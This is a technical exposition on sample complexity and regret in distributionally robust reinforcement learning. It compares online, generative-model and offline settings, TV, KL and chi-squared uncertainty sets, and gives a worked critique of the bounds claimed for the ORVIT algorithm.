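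Setting Δ = √((A − 1)/(4Kp)) makes the two environments too similar to tell apart reliably. In at least one of them, the learner often picks an action that is worse by Δ or more, and under the worst-case dynamics each such choice costs at least p̃Δ per episode. The total over K episodes is of order

p̃KΔ ≈ √(p̃ C_vr (A − 1) K).

When p̃ is a constant such as ½, this is at least of order √(C_vr K). The formula applies once K exceeds about A/p. For smaller K, the same construction with a fixed Δ gives regret linear in K, as in the earlier example where the learner never sees the bad state.

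To make C_vr exponentially large, He and colleagues choose p = 1/(2^(2A+1) − 2) and a TV radius of ½. Nature then raises the probability of reaching the rare state to p + ½, so C_vr is exactly 2^(2A). The regret is at least of order 2^A √K when K is at least 2^(2A+1) A. With ten actions, C_vr is about a million and the agent reaches the rare state about once in 2.1 million episodes. After 21 million episodes it has seen the state about ten times, and the constants in the proof still give an average loss of at least 0.018 per episode.

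The construction fixes the numbers of states and steps, so the number of actions, A, is the only measure of problem size that can grow. He and colleagues tie p to A to make the difficulty exponential in problem size, though having many actions does not by itself make a state rare.

The KL and χ² versions use a radius that is exponential in A, about 524,000 for ten actions. Few applications would call for a set that large, so these instances do not settle the claim by Ghosh and colleagues that KL and χ² sets avoid the difficulty.

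### What "matching" covers

He et al. call their upper and lower bounds matching because both grow as √(C_vr K), so no algorithm can improve on that dependence across all problems. The published lower bound contains no other parameters, but the second-to-last line of its proof has a factor of √(A − 1), where A is the number of actions, which the final line drops. With that factor, the bounds also match in their dependence on A.

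The factors S^(3/2) and H² in the upper bound have no counterpart in the lower bound, whose instances have only three states and two steps. A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning suggests how loose these factors are. Ghosh and colleagues, in the *ORVIT* paper, cite √(H³SAK) as the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning, up to logarithms. ORBIT's TV bound at C_vr = 1 is larger by a factor of S√H. With 100 states and 25 steps, that factor is 500, so the bound requires 250,000 times as many episodes. The proportionality to C_vr is well established, but the bound is a poor guide to the actual number of episodes.

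### Three small experiments

The experiment most relevant to the bottleneck is a toy problem with three steps, six states and ten actions. From the start, regardless of its action, the agent moves to a risky state with probability β and otherwise to a safe state. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in regularised robust MDPs.) The safe state leads to a reward of ½. In the risky state, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, and each of the other nine actions does so with probability ½. If the agent misses the reward, it ends in a losing state with a reward of 0.

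The uncertainty set is a TV ball of radius 1/3. Nature raises the probability of the risky state from β to β + 1/3, and after action 0 it raises the probability of losing from 1/6 to ½. For the losing state the ratio is

C_vr = [(β + 1/3) × ½] / [β × 1/6] = 3 + 1/β.

In this calculation, Nature can shift probability only between existing transitions. Without this restriction, Nature could also send the agent directly from the safe state to the losing state.

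He and colleagues trained ORBIT for 1,000 episodes, tested each policy over 2,000 runs in the worst-case environment, and repeated the procedure 50 times. The optimal policy earns ½ for every β, but the learned policies fell further below ½ as β fell and C_vr rose. The plot in their slides extends to a C_vr of about 20, where β = 1/17. At that β, the learner reaches the risky state in only about 59 of its 1,000 episodes, which allows about six tries of each action.

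The loss from a mistake in the risky state is (β + 1/3)/3, or 0.28 when C_vr is 5 and 0.13 when it is 20. The learned policies therefore did worse even though the loss from each mistake was smaller, which supports the theory. But changing β alters both C_vr and the number of nominal visits, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Varying the radius at a fixed β would have separated them. C_vr also varies only about fourfold, which is too little to distinguish square-root growth from other rates.

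The experiments also replace the theoretical bonus with c/√K, where c is a constant set by hand, between 0.001 and 1 in the published settings. With the original formula and δ = 0.05, an action in the toy problem would need about 16,600 visits at step 2 before its estimate could fall below the cap, so ORBIT could not learn which action is best in the risky state within 1,000 episodes.

#### The simulated problem

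The other two experiments ask whether robust policies do better when the environment changes. One uses a problem with three steps, five states and five actions, numbered 0 to 4. The first action, a, pays a/20 and leads to one of three states:

- a good state that pays 1 in every remaining step, with probability 0.5 − a/10;
- a worthless state with no way out, with probability 0.1;
- an intermediate state with small rewards, with probability 0.4 + a/10.

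In the test environments, a fraction w of the good state's probability moves to the worthless state. He and colleagues trained for 1,000 episodes, with radii of 0.5 for TV and KL and 1 for χ², and tested w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The non-robust policy's return fell quickly as w increased, and all the robust policies beat it once w exceeded 0.6.

That crossing point follows from the design. If play afterwards is optimal, action 0 has an expected return of 1.112 − w and action 4 has 0.624 − 0.2w, so the two are equal at w = 0.61. An ordinary learner should choose action 0. A learner with a TV radius of 0.5 should choose action 4, because its robust value is 0.28, compared with 0.08 for action 0. Choosing action 4 over action 0 lowers the expected return by 44 per cent if nothing changes, but nearly quadruples it, from 0.112 to 0.424, if w = 1.

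#### Frozen Lake

Frozen Lake is a standard test in which an agent must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. In training, the agent moves as intended with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. In testing, it also takes the opposite action with a probability between 0 and 0.3. Each run used 1,000 episodes of 25 steps, with 20 repetitions. The robust policies beat their non-robust counterpart in most cases.

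He and colleagues tuned the radii to 0.15 for TV and KL and 0.5 for χ². Reversing an action with probability x can shift up to 0.9x of the probability mass, so the tests with x of 0.2 or more lie outside the TV set, where the robust value gives no guarantee. The implementation also pooled visit counts across steps, since the ice behaves the same way throughout an episode. Each estimate therefore uses much more data than it would in the version of ORBIT in the proofs.

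Neither problem tests the information bottleneck for TV sets, because both contain fail states. These are the worthless state in one problem and the holes in the other, where falling in ends the attempt with no reward. He and colleagues prove that when a fail state exists, the worst-case dynamics for a TV set never make a transition to any other state more likely. The worst case therefore doesn't send the agent more often to states where a rarely practised decision matters. The experiments show that ORBIT runs on small problems and that its policies can withstand some changes, but they provide no evidence about how many more training episodes a large C_vr requires.

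### Can anyone know C_vr before training?

The lay summary by He and colleagues presents C_vr as a simple measure of whether robust learning is possible. It would be most useful to someone deciding how long to train, but it depends on the nominal dynamics, which the learner does not yet know. Ghosh and colleagues object in the *ORVIT* paper that coverage assumptions of this kind are hard to justify when the deployment dynamics are unknown. These assumptions are hard to justify, but the reason is that the nominal dynamics, on which the agent trains, are unknown. C_vr depends on the rewards, the nominal dynamics and the chosen uncertainty set, but not on which dynamics in that set the agent will meet at deployment.

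Data collected during training do not solve the problem either, because they give a lower limit for C_vr but no upper one. Suppose a policy has played 10,000 episodes without entering a certain state. With 95 per cent confidence, the nominal probability d of entering that state is below about 0.0003. If Nature can raise that probability to 0.1, the ratio is at least about 333, but it could also be a million or infinite. The uncertainty is greatest for the rarest states, which are also the ones likely to determine the maximum. The definition of C_vr also covers all policies, though He and colleagues note that their bounds still hold if it covers only deterministic ones.

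Offline reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty with its concentrability coefficient, which measures how far the state visits of the optimal policy depart from those in the dataset. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can compute this coefficient exactly from data, because its definition involves the unknown optimal policy. Practitioners use substitutes such as density-ratio estimates and effective sample sizes. These could also flag poorly covered states in robust learning, but only among states that appear in the data.

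Prior knowledge can supply an upper limit on C_vr. If every policy reaches every state at every step with nominal probability at least 1 per cent, C_vr is at most 100, because q cannot exceed 1, but few environments satisfy this condition. A weaker condition is that every possible transition has nominal probability at least p_min and Nature cannot create new ones. Under TV, each transition then contributes a factor of at most 1 + ρ/p_min. For ρ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.05 the factor is 3, so the limit over the 24 transitions of a 25-step episode is 3²⁴, or about 280 billion. The true C_vr may be far smaller, but showing that would require a different argument.

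Another option is to avoid relying on the maximum ratio, as *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) does for a change of policy in a fixed environment. It sets a threshold c and adds to the error bound the probability that the new policy leads to a situation whose ratio exceeds c. The rest of the bound grows with √c, so a few extreme ratios no longer make it infinite. A similar bound for robust learning would be finite even in the two-state example, but it would include the worst-case probability of 0.1 of reaching the bad state at step 2, which more training would not reduce. The paper does not claim that a user can estimate these probabilities from an arbitrary finite dataset.

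## Does a simulator that can be queried anywhere, or a large dataset, solve the problem?

The regret bounds in the previous section apply to a learner that plays whole episodes from a fixed start. A generative model removes the bottleneck because the learner can sample transitions from a state without reaching it first. A fixed dataset helps only if it contains the states that matter under the worst-case dynamics, and even a large dataset may not contain them.

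### Sampling any state on request

With a generative model, the learner can estimate the nominal probabilities and next-state values that a robust backup needs in every state. In the two-state example, sampling each action 20 times in the bad state identifies the better action with probability above 95 per cent, which no number of training episodes can do.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simple method for the discounted problem with this kind of access. The learner draws N next states for every state and action, or NSA samples in total. It takes the observed frequencies as its estimate of P° and repeats the robust backup until the values settle. There is no exploration bonus. For total variation (TV) sets and small enough ε, the learned policy is within ε of the best robust value from every state if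 the total number of samples is of order

SA / [ (1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, ρ) × ε² ],

up to logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues also constructed pairs of robust MDPs that set a matching lower limit. With fewer samples than a constant times this number, any method misses the target with probability at least 1/8 in one of the two. The upper and lower bounds agree for all radii except those close to 1.

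The formula contains neither C_vr nor any other measure of how rarely training visits a state. An ordinary MDP needs SA/[(1 − γ)³ε²] samples, so the robust problem is never harder in this setting, up to constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, the robust problem needs about 20 times fewer samples. A larger radius reduces the number of samples here, although it makes online learning harder by raising C_vr. Estimating worst-case values under TV is no harder than estimating ordinary ones, so the extra difficulty online comes from reaching the states.

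### Why a larger radius can need fewer samples

Nature can always move some probability to the worst state, which limits how much better the best state can be. Let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest robust values of a policy. In any state, Nature may keep the nominal next-state distribution with weight 1 − ρ and put the remaining ρ on the worst state. Since a reward is at most 1,

V_max ≤ 1 + γ(1 − ρ)V_max + γρV_min.

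Subtracting V_min from both sides, and using the fact that γV_min is no larger than V_min, gives

V_max − V_min ≤ 1 / (1 − γ + γρ).

With γ = 0.99, the range of values can reach 100 in an ordinary MDP but is at most 4.8 when ρ = 0.2. Shi and colleagues use a slightly looser version of this bound.

A smaller range means next-state values vary less, so N samples give a more accurate average. The errors accumulate over the discounted future to a total of order √(range/N) / (1 − γ). Setting this equal to ε gives N of order range/[(1 − γ)²ε²], which is the rate above.

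Robust learning under TV is easier than ordinary learning only if we measure errors in absolute reward. The comparison keeps ε fixed while the values move closer together. If ε must instead be a fixed fraction of their range, the same formula gives about 20 times more samples at ρ = 0.2 than at ρ = 0.

### Other sets, and long-run averages

Not every set gives this saving. Chen and colleagues explain that a TV backup changes roughly linearly with errors in the estimated probabilities. But a χ² set changes shape with its centre, so a small error in the centre can produce a much larger error in the worst-case value. They also give sharper χ² rates than the 2023 paper.

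For KL sets, the bounds proved in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) depend on p_min, the smallest positive nominal transition probability. The paper also cites earlier work that found the same rate for sets defined by L_p distances as for TV sets. The L_p family includes TV up to a factor of ½. The table compares the rates for TV, χ² and KL sets with that of an ordinary MDP, ignoring constants and logarithms.

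| Set and radius | Samples relative to an ordinary MDP | Where upper and lower bounds match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV | min(1, (1 − γ)/ρ) | All radii not close to 1 |
| χ² | 1 + max(√ρ, ρ)/(1 − γ) | ρ below about (1 − γ)² or above about 1 |
| KL, with ρ below both (1 − γ)² and p_min | 1 | Throughout |
| KL, with ρ from 1 to ln(1/p_min), if p_min ≥ 1 − γ | e^ρ/(1 − γ) | Throughout |

Unlike ORBIT's KL bound, the bound in the third row approaches the sample complexity of an ordinary MDP as the radius approaches zero. The sample complexity for KL sets is still not fully known, though. When p_min is at least 1 − γ, the upper and lower bounds for intermediate radii differ by a factor of up to 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.99. The gaps can be wider when p_min is smaller.

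Once a KL radius reaches ln(1/p_min), which is about 4.6 for p_min = 0.01, Nature can put all the probability on the worst next state that is possible under P°. The exact probabilities then no longer matter, and the learner only needs to see each possible next state once. Wang and colleagues show that this takes about SA/p_min samples, whatever the value of ε.

Even with a generative model, a transition with probability 0.01 still takes about 100 draws to observe. But these small probabilities no longer multiply along a path. If a car leaves the road only after two such transitions in a row, a learner that plays episodes sees this about once in 10,000 attempts. With a generative model, the learner can sample each of the two states directly, so about 100 draws in each are enough to see both transitions.

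Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, determined the sample complexity for another objective, the long-run average reward per step, again with TV sets and a generative model. They assume that, under every policy and all dynamics in the set, the process has a single group of states that it keeps returning to. The number of samples needed depends on the bias span, which measures how much more total reward the best starting state yields than the worst, relative to the long-run average. B₀ denotes the span of the nominal problem and B_ρ that of the robust one.

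The best robust average is at most ρB₀ below the best nominal average. If ε is larger than about ρB₀, a learner can ignore the uncertainty set altogether and still meet its target, and SA × min(B₀, B_ρ)/ε² samples are enough. For smaller ε, the number rises to

SA × [ min(B₀, B_ρ) + ρB_ρ² ] / ε².

The lower bounds match in both cases, up to logarithmic factors. With B₀ = 5, B_ρ = 50 and ρ = ε = 0.01, the bracket is 5 + 25 = 30, so the robust problem requires six times as many samples as the nominal one.

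#### Who has a generative model?

The people who have a simulator they can query anywhere are mostly those who write their own. The developer of an inventory model can set the stock to any level and draw one day's demand, and many physics engines accept any position and velocity. A hospital cannot put a patient into a chosen state, and a carmaker that tests on public roads cannot choose the state of the traffic.

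Even those who have such a simulator face two practical limits. First, the method above samples every state and action, and a state described by ten quantities with 100 levels each has 10²⁰ possible values. Second, the simulator has to be right about states that training never visits. If developers calibrated a driving simulator only on dry roads, the next state it returns for a skid depends on their assumptions about tyres, so the missing information has to come from their knowledge of physics.

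### What a fixed dataset has to cover

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* that offline data usually come from a simulator or from historical measurements. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) identify two mismatches in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The behaviour policy that generated the data differs from the policy the learner wants, and the nominal dynamics differ from the other dynamics in the uncertainty set. Coverage conditions limit one or both mismatches.

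**Full coverage.** Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data with state s and action a, and let d(s, a) be the discounted frequency of that pair under some policy and the nominal dynamics. Panaganti and colleagues assume that there is a finite constant C with

d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ √C for every policy, state and action.

This condition covers all policies but only the nominal dynamics. In the two-state example, a dataset with both actions in the good state satisfies it without visiting the bad state. Panaganti and colleagues avoid this problem because they also assume a fail state. They introduce it so that they don't have to search a large state space for the lowest value. But it also means that the worst case in a total-variation uncertainty set makes no state more likely except the fail state, so nominal coverage is enough in every state where the choice of action matters.

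**Robust partial coverage.** Let dᵇₕ(s, a) be the probability that the behaviour policy is in state s at step h and takes action a under the nominal dynamics. Let d*ₕ(s, a; P) be the same probability for the optimal robust policy under dynamics P. Blanchet and colleagues require

C = max over h and P in the uncertainty set of Σ over s, a of d*ₕ(s, a; P)² / dᵇₕ(s, a)

to be finite. The data need to cover only one policy, but they must do so under all the dynamics in the set.

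**Clipped concentrability.** Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, work with KL sets and use the largest single ratio:

C_rob = max over s, a, h and P in the uncertainty set of min( d*ₕ(s, a; P), 1/S ) / dᵇₕ(s, a),

where 0/0 counts as zero. The cap of 1/S limits the influence of states that the optimal policy visits often. If a generative model spreads its samples evenly, dᵇ is 1/(SA) everywhere and C_rob is at most A, however large the radius.

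With TV sets that allow new transitions, Nature can send the optimal policy to any state with probability ρ from step 2 onwards. The coefficient of Blanchet and colleagues is therefore infinite unless the data include the optimal action in every state at each of those steps. Coverage is thus "partial" only in that the data may omit inferior actions.

#### An expert's log that is not enough

Suppose a delivery robot makes two decisions. Whatever it does first, it arrives in a corridor with probability 0.999 and at a stairwell with probability 0.001. In the corridor, either action earns 1. At the stairwell, reversing earns 0.6 and driving on earns 0. A KL set of radius 0.367 lets Nature raise the probability of the stairwell to 0.1. The dataset contains 1,000 episodes of an expert following the optimal robust policy.

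This is the best possible coverage of that policy under the nominal dynamics. Both coefficients equal 1 if the radius is zero. At a radius of 0.367, Blanchet and colleagues' coefficient is 0.9²/0.999 + 0.1²/0.001 = 10.8, and Shi and Chi's is 0.1/0.001 = 100.

The probability that none of the 1,000 episodes includes the stairwell is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. In that case the learner has no evidence about what to do there. Driving on would lose an average of 0.0006 per episode under the nominal dynamics but 0.06 under the worst-case dynamics.

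Better algorithms cannot remove the dependence on coverage. Shi and Chi prove that their method needs a number of episodes proportional to C_rob. They also prove lower bounds proportional to C_rob for small radii and for radii near ln(1/P_min), where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability under the optimal policy. C_rob therefore plays much the same role offline as C_vr does online, but C_vr compares each policy with itself under two sets of dynamics, while C_rob compares one policy with the dataset.

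### Pessimism about the data as well as the dynamics

A robust backup protects against dynamics near the estimated ones, so it can fail if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the robot's log contains no visits to the stairwell. The estimated probability of reaching it is then zero, and a KL set cannot raise a zero probability, so the backup gives no protection against transitions missing from the data. The computed robust value is 1, whereas the true robust value is 0.96 for a robot that reverses and 0.9 for one that drives on.

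Offline methods therefore add a second kind of pessimism, about estimation error. Shi and Chi subtract a penalty from the robust backup for each step, state and action:

b = min{ c × (H/ρ) × √( L / (p̂ n) ), H },

where n is the number of samples, p̂ is the smallest positive transition probability estimated from them, L is a logarithmic term and c is a constant. If n = 0, the penalty is H. They replace any negative result with zero, so an action that never appears in the data has an estimated value of zero. ORBIT's bonus does the opposite, because an online learner can test an unfamiliar action.

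Blanchet and colleagues combine the two kinds of pessimism in a nested minimum. They first build a confidence region, which contains the true nominal dynamics with high probability. The score of a policy π is

J(π) is the lowest expected return of π under any P′ in the uncertainty set around any P in the confidence region.

The learner chooses the policy with the highest score, π̂. The following argument shows why it is enough for the data to cover one policy. Write V(π) for the true robust value and π* for the optimal robust policy. If the confidence region contains P°, no score can exceed the true robust value, so V(π̂) ≥ J(π̂). The learner chose π̂ for its score, so J(π̂) ≥ J(π*). Therefore

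V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − J(π*).

The right-hand side depends only on estimation errors along the paths that π* follows under dynamics in the uncertainty set. With finitely many states and a total-variation uncertainty set, Blanchet and colleagues bound it by order H²√(C S²A/n) for n episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

Pessimism corrects for lucky samples. Suppose 1,000 trials of one action averaged 0.7 and two trials of another averaged 1.0. A learner without a penalty picks the second. Subtracting a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, gives scores of 0.67 and 0.29, so the learner picks the first. Pessimism can also steer the policy away from states with little data, if some route avoids them under all the dynamics in the set.

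It cannot replace missing evidence. If the log has no data from the stairwell, both actions there have an estimated value of zero, so the choice between them is arbitrary. A total variation (TV) uncertainty set that allows new transitions also leaves no safe route, because the adversary can move the agent from any state to any other.

The theorems' conditions reflect these limits. Blanchet and colleagues' guarantee is vacuous when C is infinite. Shi and Chi's holds only when the number of episodes exceeds 1/(d_min P_min) times a constant and a logarithmic factor. Here d_min is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair in the data-generating process, and P_min is the smallest positive transition probability from any such pair. For the robot, both are 0.001, so the threshold is some multiple of a million episodes. A log of that size would contain at least about a thousand visits to the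 stairwell.

#### Who has such data?

Many organisations have logs but little freedom to experiment. Blanchet and colleagues say that collecting data online can be costly and risky in healthcare and autonomous driving. An organisation usually cannot choose what its logs contain, and routine operation produces few records of rare states.

However, some logs contain data that online training cannot supply. Shi and Chi allow the logged episodes to start from a different distribution of states than the episodes used to judge the policy. For example, a carmaker's tests on a skid pad begin with the car already sliding. If one logged episode in ten began in the bad state of the two-state example, and these episodes included both actions, a moderate number of episodes would be enough to identify the better action.

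### Adding online episodes, or resetting the simulator

A learner with a log may also be able to play new episodes. Panaganti and co-workers proposed this hybrid form of robust learning in 2024. Suppose the log has n episodes and visits a state with probability dᵇ per episode, and the learner then plays K episodes with a policy that visits it with probability d. The expected number of visits is

n dᵇ + K d.

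Online play can fill gaps in the data caused by the behaviour policy, because the learner can choose actions that policy avoided. It helps much less with gaps caused by the nominal dynamics. The robot needs about 100,000 more episodes to visit the stairwell another 100 times, and in the two-state example d is zero, so new episodes never help.

Combining the two sources works best if the log covers the states that training rarely reaches and online play covers the rest. This might be true for a robotics laboratory with records of falls and a working simulator, or for a retailer with old sales records and a model of its warehouse. The records must follow the same transition probabilities as the simulator, or the pooled frequencies will not match either source.

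The ability to reset a simulator is often more useful than extra episodes. If a simulator can start from any state at any step, the learner can set the state, take one action and observe the result, which amounts to a generative model. Many simulators can only save a state that occurred during play and return to it later.

Saving helps most when a rare state lies at the end of a sequence of unlikely transitions. If each of five successive transitions has probability 0.1, ordinary play reaches the last state about once in 100,000 attempts. If a learner knows which states are worth saving and saves its progress after each transition, it needs about ten attempts per transition, or 50 in all.

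Saving the simulator's state helps less when the bad state can only be reached through one extremely unlikely transition. In the variant of the two-state example where that transition has probability 2⁻³⁰, the first visit still takes about 37 million episodes. After that, another 99 visits would take 3.7 billion more episodes by ordinary play, but only 99 resets to a saved copy.

Game emulators and most software simulators can save and restore a state. With a physical robot, a technician can set up some starting positions by hand, but slowly and only where it is safe. If the nominal dynamics never reach the bad state, it can't be saved, so someone who understands the simulator has to construct it.

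## Do KL and chi-squared uncertainty sets avoid the difficulty?

KL and chi-squared (χ²) uncertainty sets rule out the extreme case in which training never reaches the decisive state. In the August 2025 version of the *ORVIT* paper, Ghosh and colleagues write that TV sets can cause information deficits but χ² and KL sets do not. But He and colleagues (2025) prove lower bounds of order √(C_vr K) for all three. In a chain of coin flips, the bottleneck persists under both χ² and KL sets when the radius is fixed, although a χ² set weakens the effect of any single rare transition.

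### What support inclusion rules out

Every distribution in a χ² or KL set gives zero probability to any next state that has zero probability under P°, because otherwise its distance from P° would be infinite. This property, called support inclusion, extends from single transitions to whole episodes, so any path that is possible under the worst-case dynamics is also possible in training. C_vr is therefore always finite when there are finitely many states.

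In the two-state example of Lu and colleagues, Nature can then no longer reach the bad state, so the learner has no regret.

Support inclusion does not limit how much a small probability can grow. The table shows the highest probability that Nature can assign to a single next state when the radius is 0.1.

| Nominal probability | TV | KL | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.081 | 0.042 |
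| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.0033 |
| 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.00032 |

Under TV, the limit hardly depends on how rare the state is. Under χ² it falls with the square root of the nominal probability. The sum of P²/P° over next states equals 1 plus the χ² distance, so no single term can exceed 1 + ρ. If p is the nominal probability of a state and q its worst-case probability, then

q² ≤ (1 + ρ) p.

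This inequality supports the view of Ghosh and colleagues, at least for a single transition. The hard instances of He and colleagues have one rare transition and regret of order √(q C_vr (A − 1) K). Here C_vr = q/p, so q C_vr = q²/p, which is at most 1 + ρ. With a fixed χ² radius, these instances therefore stay easy however rare the state is, which is why He and colleagues needed an exponentially large radius to make them hard.

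KL sets give much less protection than χ² sets. In the 2^(−H) variant of the two-state example with H = 30, the good state leads to the bad one with a probability of about one in a billion. A KL set of radius 0.1 lets Nature raise this to 0.7 per cent per transition, so about 18 per cent of worst-case episodes visit the bad state. With a χ² set of the same radius, only about one worst-case episode in 3,600 visits it.

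### What the ORVIT paper now claims

Ghosh and colleagues retitled their paper *ORVIT* (Optimistic Robust Value Iteration) in November 2025, and AAAI accepted it for 2026. The AAAI version drops the remark that deficits do not arise for χ² and KL sets. They now call the information deficit a major challenge and say their method addresses it without requiring a fail state, a lowest optimal robust value of zero or a bound on C_vr. The only condition in their theorems applies to KL sets, where every positive nominal transition probability must exceed some constant P_min.

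ORVIT keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each robust value. It computes both with robust backups on the estimated dynamics, adds a bonus to the upper estimate and subtracts it from the lower one. In each state, it takes the action with the highest upper estimate. For χ² sets, the bonus depends on the number of visits, the estimated variance of the next-step values, and the current gap between the two estimates.

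The table gives the regret bounds that Ghosh and colleagues state, up to logarithmic factors.

| Set | Upper bound for ORVIT | Lower bound for any algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| χ² | √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK) | √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK) |
| KL | √(H⁴ exp(2H²) SAK / (P_min ρ²)) | √(H⁴SAK / ((1 − P_min) ρ²)) |

For χ² sets, the upper bound is polynomial in the horizon and does not contain C_vr. If it holds for every χ² problem, rare states never force a learner to use exponentially many episodes. Testing this at a fixed radius requires a path with more than one uncertain transition before the decision, and the hard instances of He and colleagues have only one.

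### A chain of fair coin flips

The calculations on the following chain are this reference's own. Each episode begins at the top of a chain with n transitions. At each transition, whatever the agent does, the process moves down one level with nominal probability 1/2 and otherwise goes to a safe state. At the bottom, one action leads to a state worth 1/2 and the other to a state worth 0, and the learner does not know which action is better. The safe state and the state worth 1/2 give their rewards once, on arrival, and then lead to the state worth 0, where the process stays without further reward. The problem has n + 4 states, two actions and a horizon of n + 2.

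Nature wants the process to go down, because the bottom is worth at most 1/2 and the safe state is worth 1. Under a χ² set, the highest probability it can give to a downward move is

1/2 + √(ρ × 1/2 × 1/2) = (1 + √ρ)/2.

A chi-squared set of radius 0.64 allows a transition probability to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A KL set of radius 0.368 allows the same change, because 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. The last move, from the bottom, is certain under the nominal dynamics, so neither set can change it.

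For n = 20, the process reaches the bottom with these probabilities:

- 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, in training;
- 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, in the worst case.

Their ratio is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. No single transition is rare, and Nature less than doubles the probability of each one, but the factors multiply.

The wrong action at the bottom lowers the robust value by 0.12 × 1/2 = 0.061. The learner has no evidence about which action is wrong until it reaches the bottom, which takes about 1.05 million episodes on average. By the same argument as in the two-state example, its average loss until then is at least 0.030 per episode in one of the two possible environments. The best robust value is 0.939, so this is a loss of about 3 per cent.

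With a χ² radius of 1 or a KL radius of ln 2 (about 0.69), Nature can raise the probability of each downward move to 1, so the worst-case dynamics reach the bottom with certainty. The best robust value is then 1/2, and a learner that guesses once it reaches the bottom loses half of that on average.

### What the chain implies for a polynomial bound

Let q be the worst-case probability of each downward move. If K is at most 2^(n−1), the probability that the learner has never seen the bottom is at least 1/2 throughout training. Its expected regret is therefore at least qⁿK/8 in one of the two environments. When K equals 2^(n−1), this is a constant multiple of

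(√2 q)ⁿ √K.

The factor in front of √K grows like 1.27ⁿ for q = 0.9 and 1.41ⁿ for q = 1. The number of states and the horizon grow only linearly in n, so no bound of the form √K times a fixed polynomial in H, S and A can hold for every n. The χ² bound for ORVIT has this form, so it can't hold in general.

A chain with n = 20 is too short to show the contradiction numerically. The next table uses a χ² radius of 1 and a target accuracy of 0.1, which guessing does not achieve. It compares ORVIT's stated sample complexity, H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/ε² (omitting constants and logarithms), with the average number of training steps before the first visit to the bottom.

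| n | Steps before the first visit | Stated sample complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 40 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 60 | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹³ |

The two columns cross at about n = 35, but constants would move the crossing. The constant in the August 2025 version's proof includes a factor of (1 + 16√ρ/H)^H, which for a radius of 1 approaches about 9 million as H grows. Because the factor stays below that limit, a long enough chain still violates the bound.

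The √K dependence can still be right. Once the learner has visited the bottom, it knows which action is better and its regret stops growing, so c√K is a valid bound for any particular chain if c can be exponentially large in n. Ghosh and colleagues define their order notation in terms of K only, which, read literally, allows such a c. But then the factor H⁴ would not describe how regret depends on the horizon, and neither the stated sample complexity nor the claim of near-optimality would follow.

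#### The step that fails

The chain also points to the step where the August 2025 proof goes wrong. The proof must bound the difference between the worst-case backups of the upper and lower estimates. One valid bound is the expected gap between the estimates at the next step under the worst-case dynamics. Rewriting that expectation in terms of visits under the nominal dynamics would bring back a ratio such as C_vr.

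Ghosh and colleagues instead drop the lower estimate and use the nominal expectation of the upper estimate as the bound, which is valid but loose. They then subtract the gap the learner encounters at the next step and use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to control the sum of these remainders. That inequality limits how far a sum of fluctuations can rise if each has an expected value of zero or less. But the expected value of each remainder here is the nominal expectation of the lower estimate, which is generally positive and approaches the robust value as the learner improves. The sum can therefore grow in proportion to K instead of √K.

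#### Small radii

The coin can also be biased. If the nominal probability of each downward move is 1/(1 + ρ), a χ² adversary can raise it to 1. A training episode then reaches the bottom with probability (1 + ρ)^(−n), and the factor in front of √K grows like (1 + ρ)^(n/2). Every fixed positive radius therefore has chains that need exponentially many episodes, but the growth is slow when the radius is small. With ρ = 0.05, it takes 283 transitions for the probability of reaching the bottom to fall to about one in a million.

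No χ² problem can be much worse than this. The quantity "1 plus the χ² distance" multiplies along an episode, so it is at most (1 + ρ)^(h−1) for the path up to step h. The inequality for a single transition then becomes

qₕ(s)² ≤ (1 + ρ)^(h−1) dₕ(s),

where qₕ(s) and dₕ(s) are the worst-case and nominal probabilities of being in state s at step h. If we use this inequality in the proof of ORBIT's bound, a factor of (1 + ρ)^((H−1)/2) replaces √C_vr in front of √K. For a radius of 1/H or less, that factor is below 1.65. Ghosh and colleagues are therefore right that rare states do little harm under χ² sets if the radius is this small. For an episode of 25 steps, the condition is ρ ≤ 0.04.

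### The exponential factor for KL sets

The chain is consistent with ORVIT's bound for KL sets, because that bound contains exp(2H²) under the square root. This factor is so large that the bound has little practical use. Regret cannot exceed HK, and the bound falls below HK only when K exceeds H² exp(2H²)SA/(P_min ρ²). With a horizon of 5, exp(2H²) is about 5 × 10²¹. For the chain with n = 20, it is about 10⁴²⁰, although a few million episodes are enough to find the better action.

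C_vr is usually much smaller than exp(2H²). Nature can raise the probability of a transition by a factor of at most 1/P_min, so C_vr is at most (1/P_min)^(H−1) for a KL set. In the chain, where only the 20 coin flips are uncertain, it is at most 2²⁰. A bound that contains exp(2H²) instead of C_vr is therefore an improvement only if P_min is below roughly e^(−2H).

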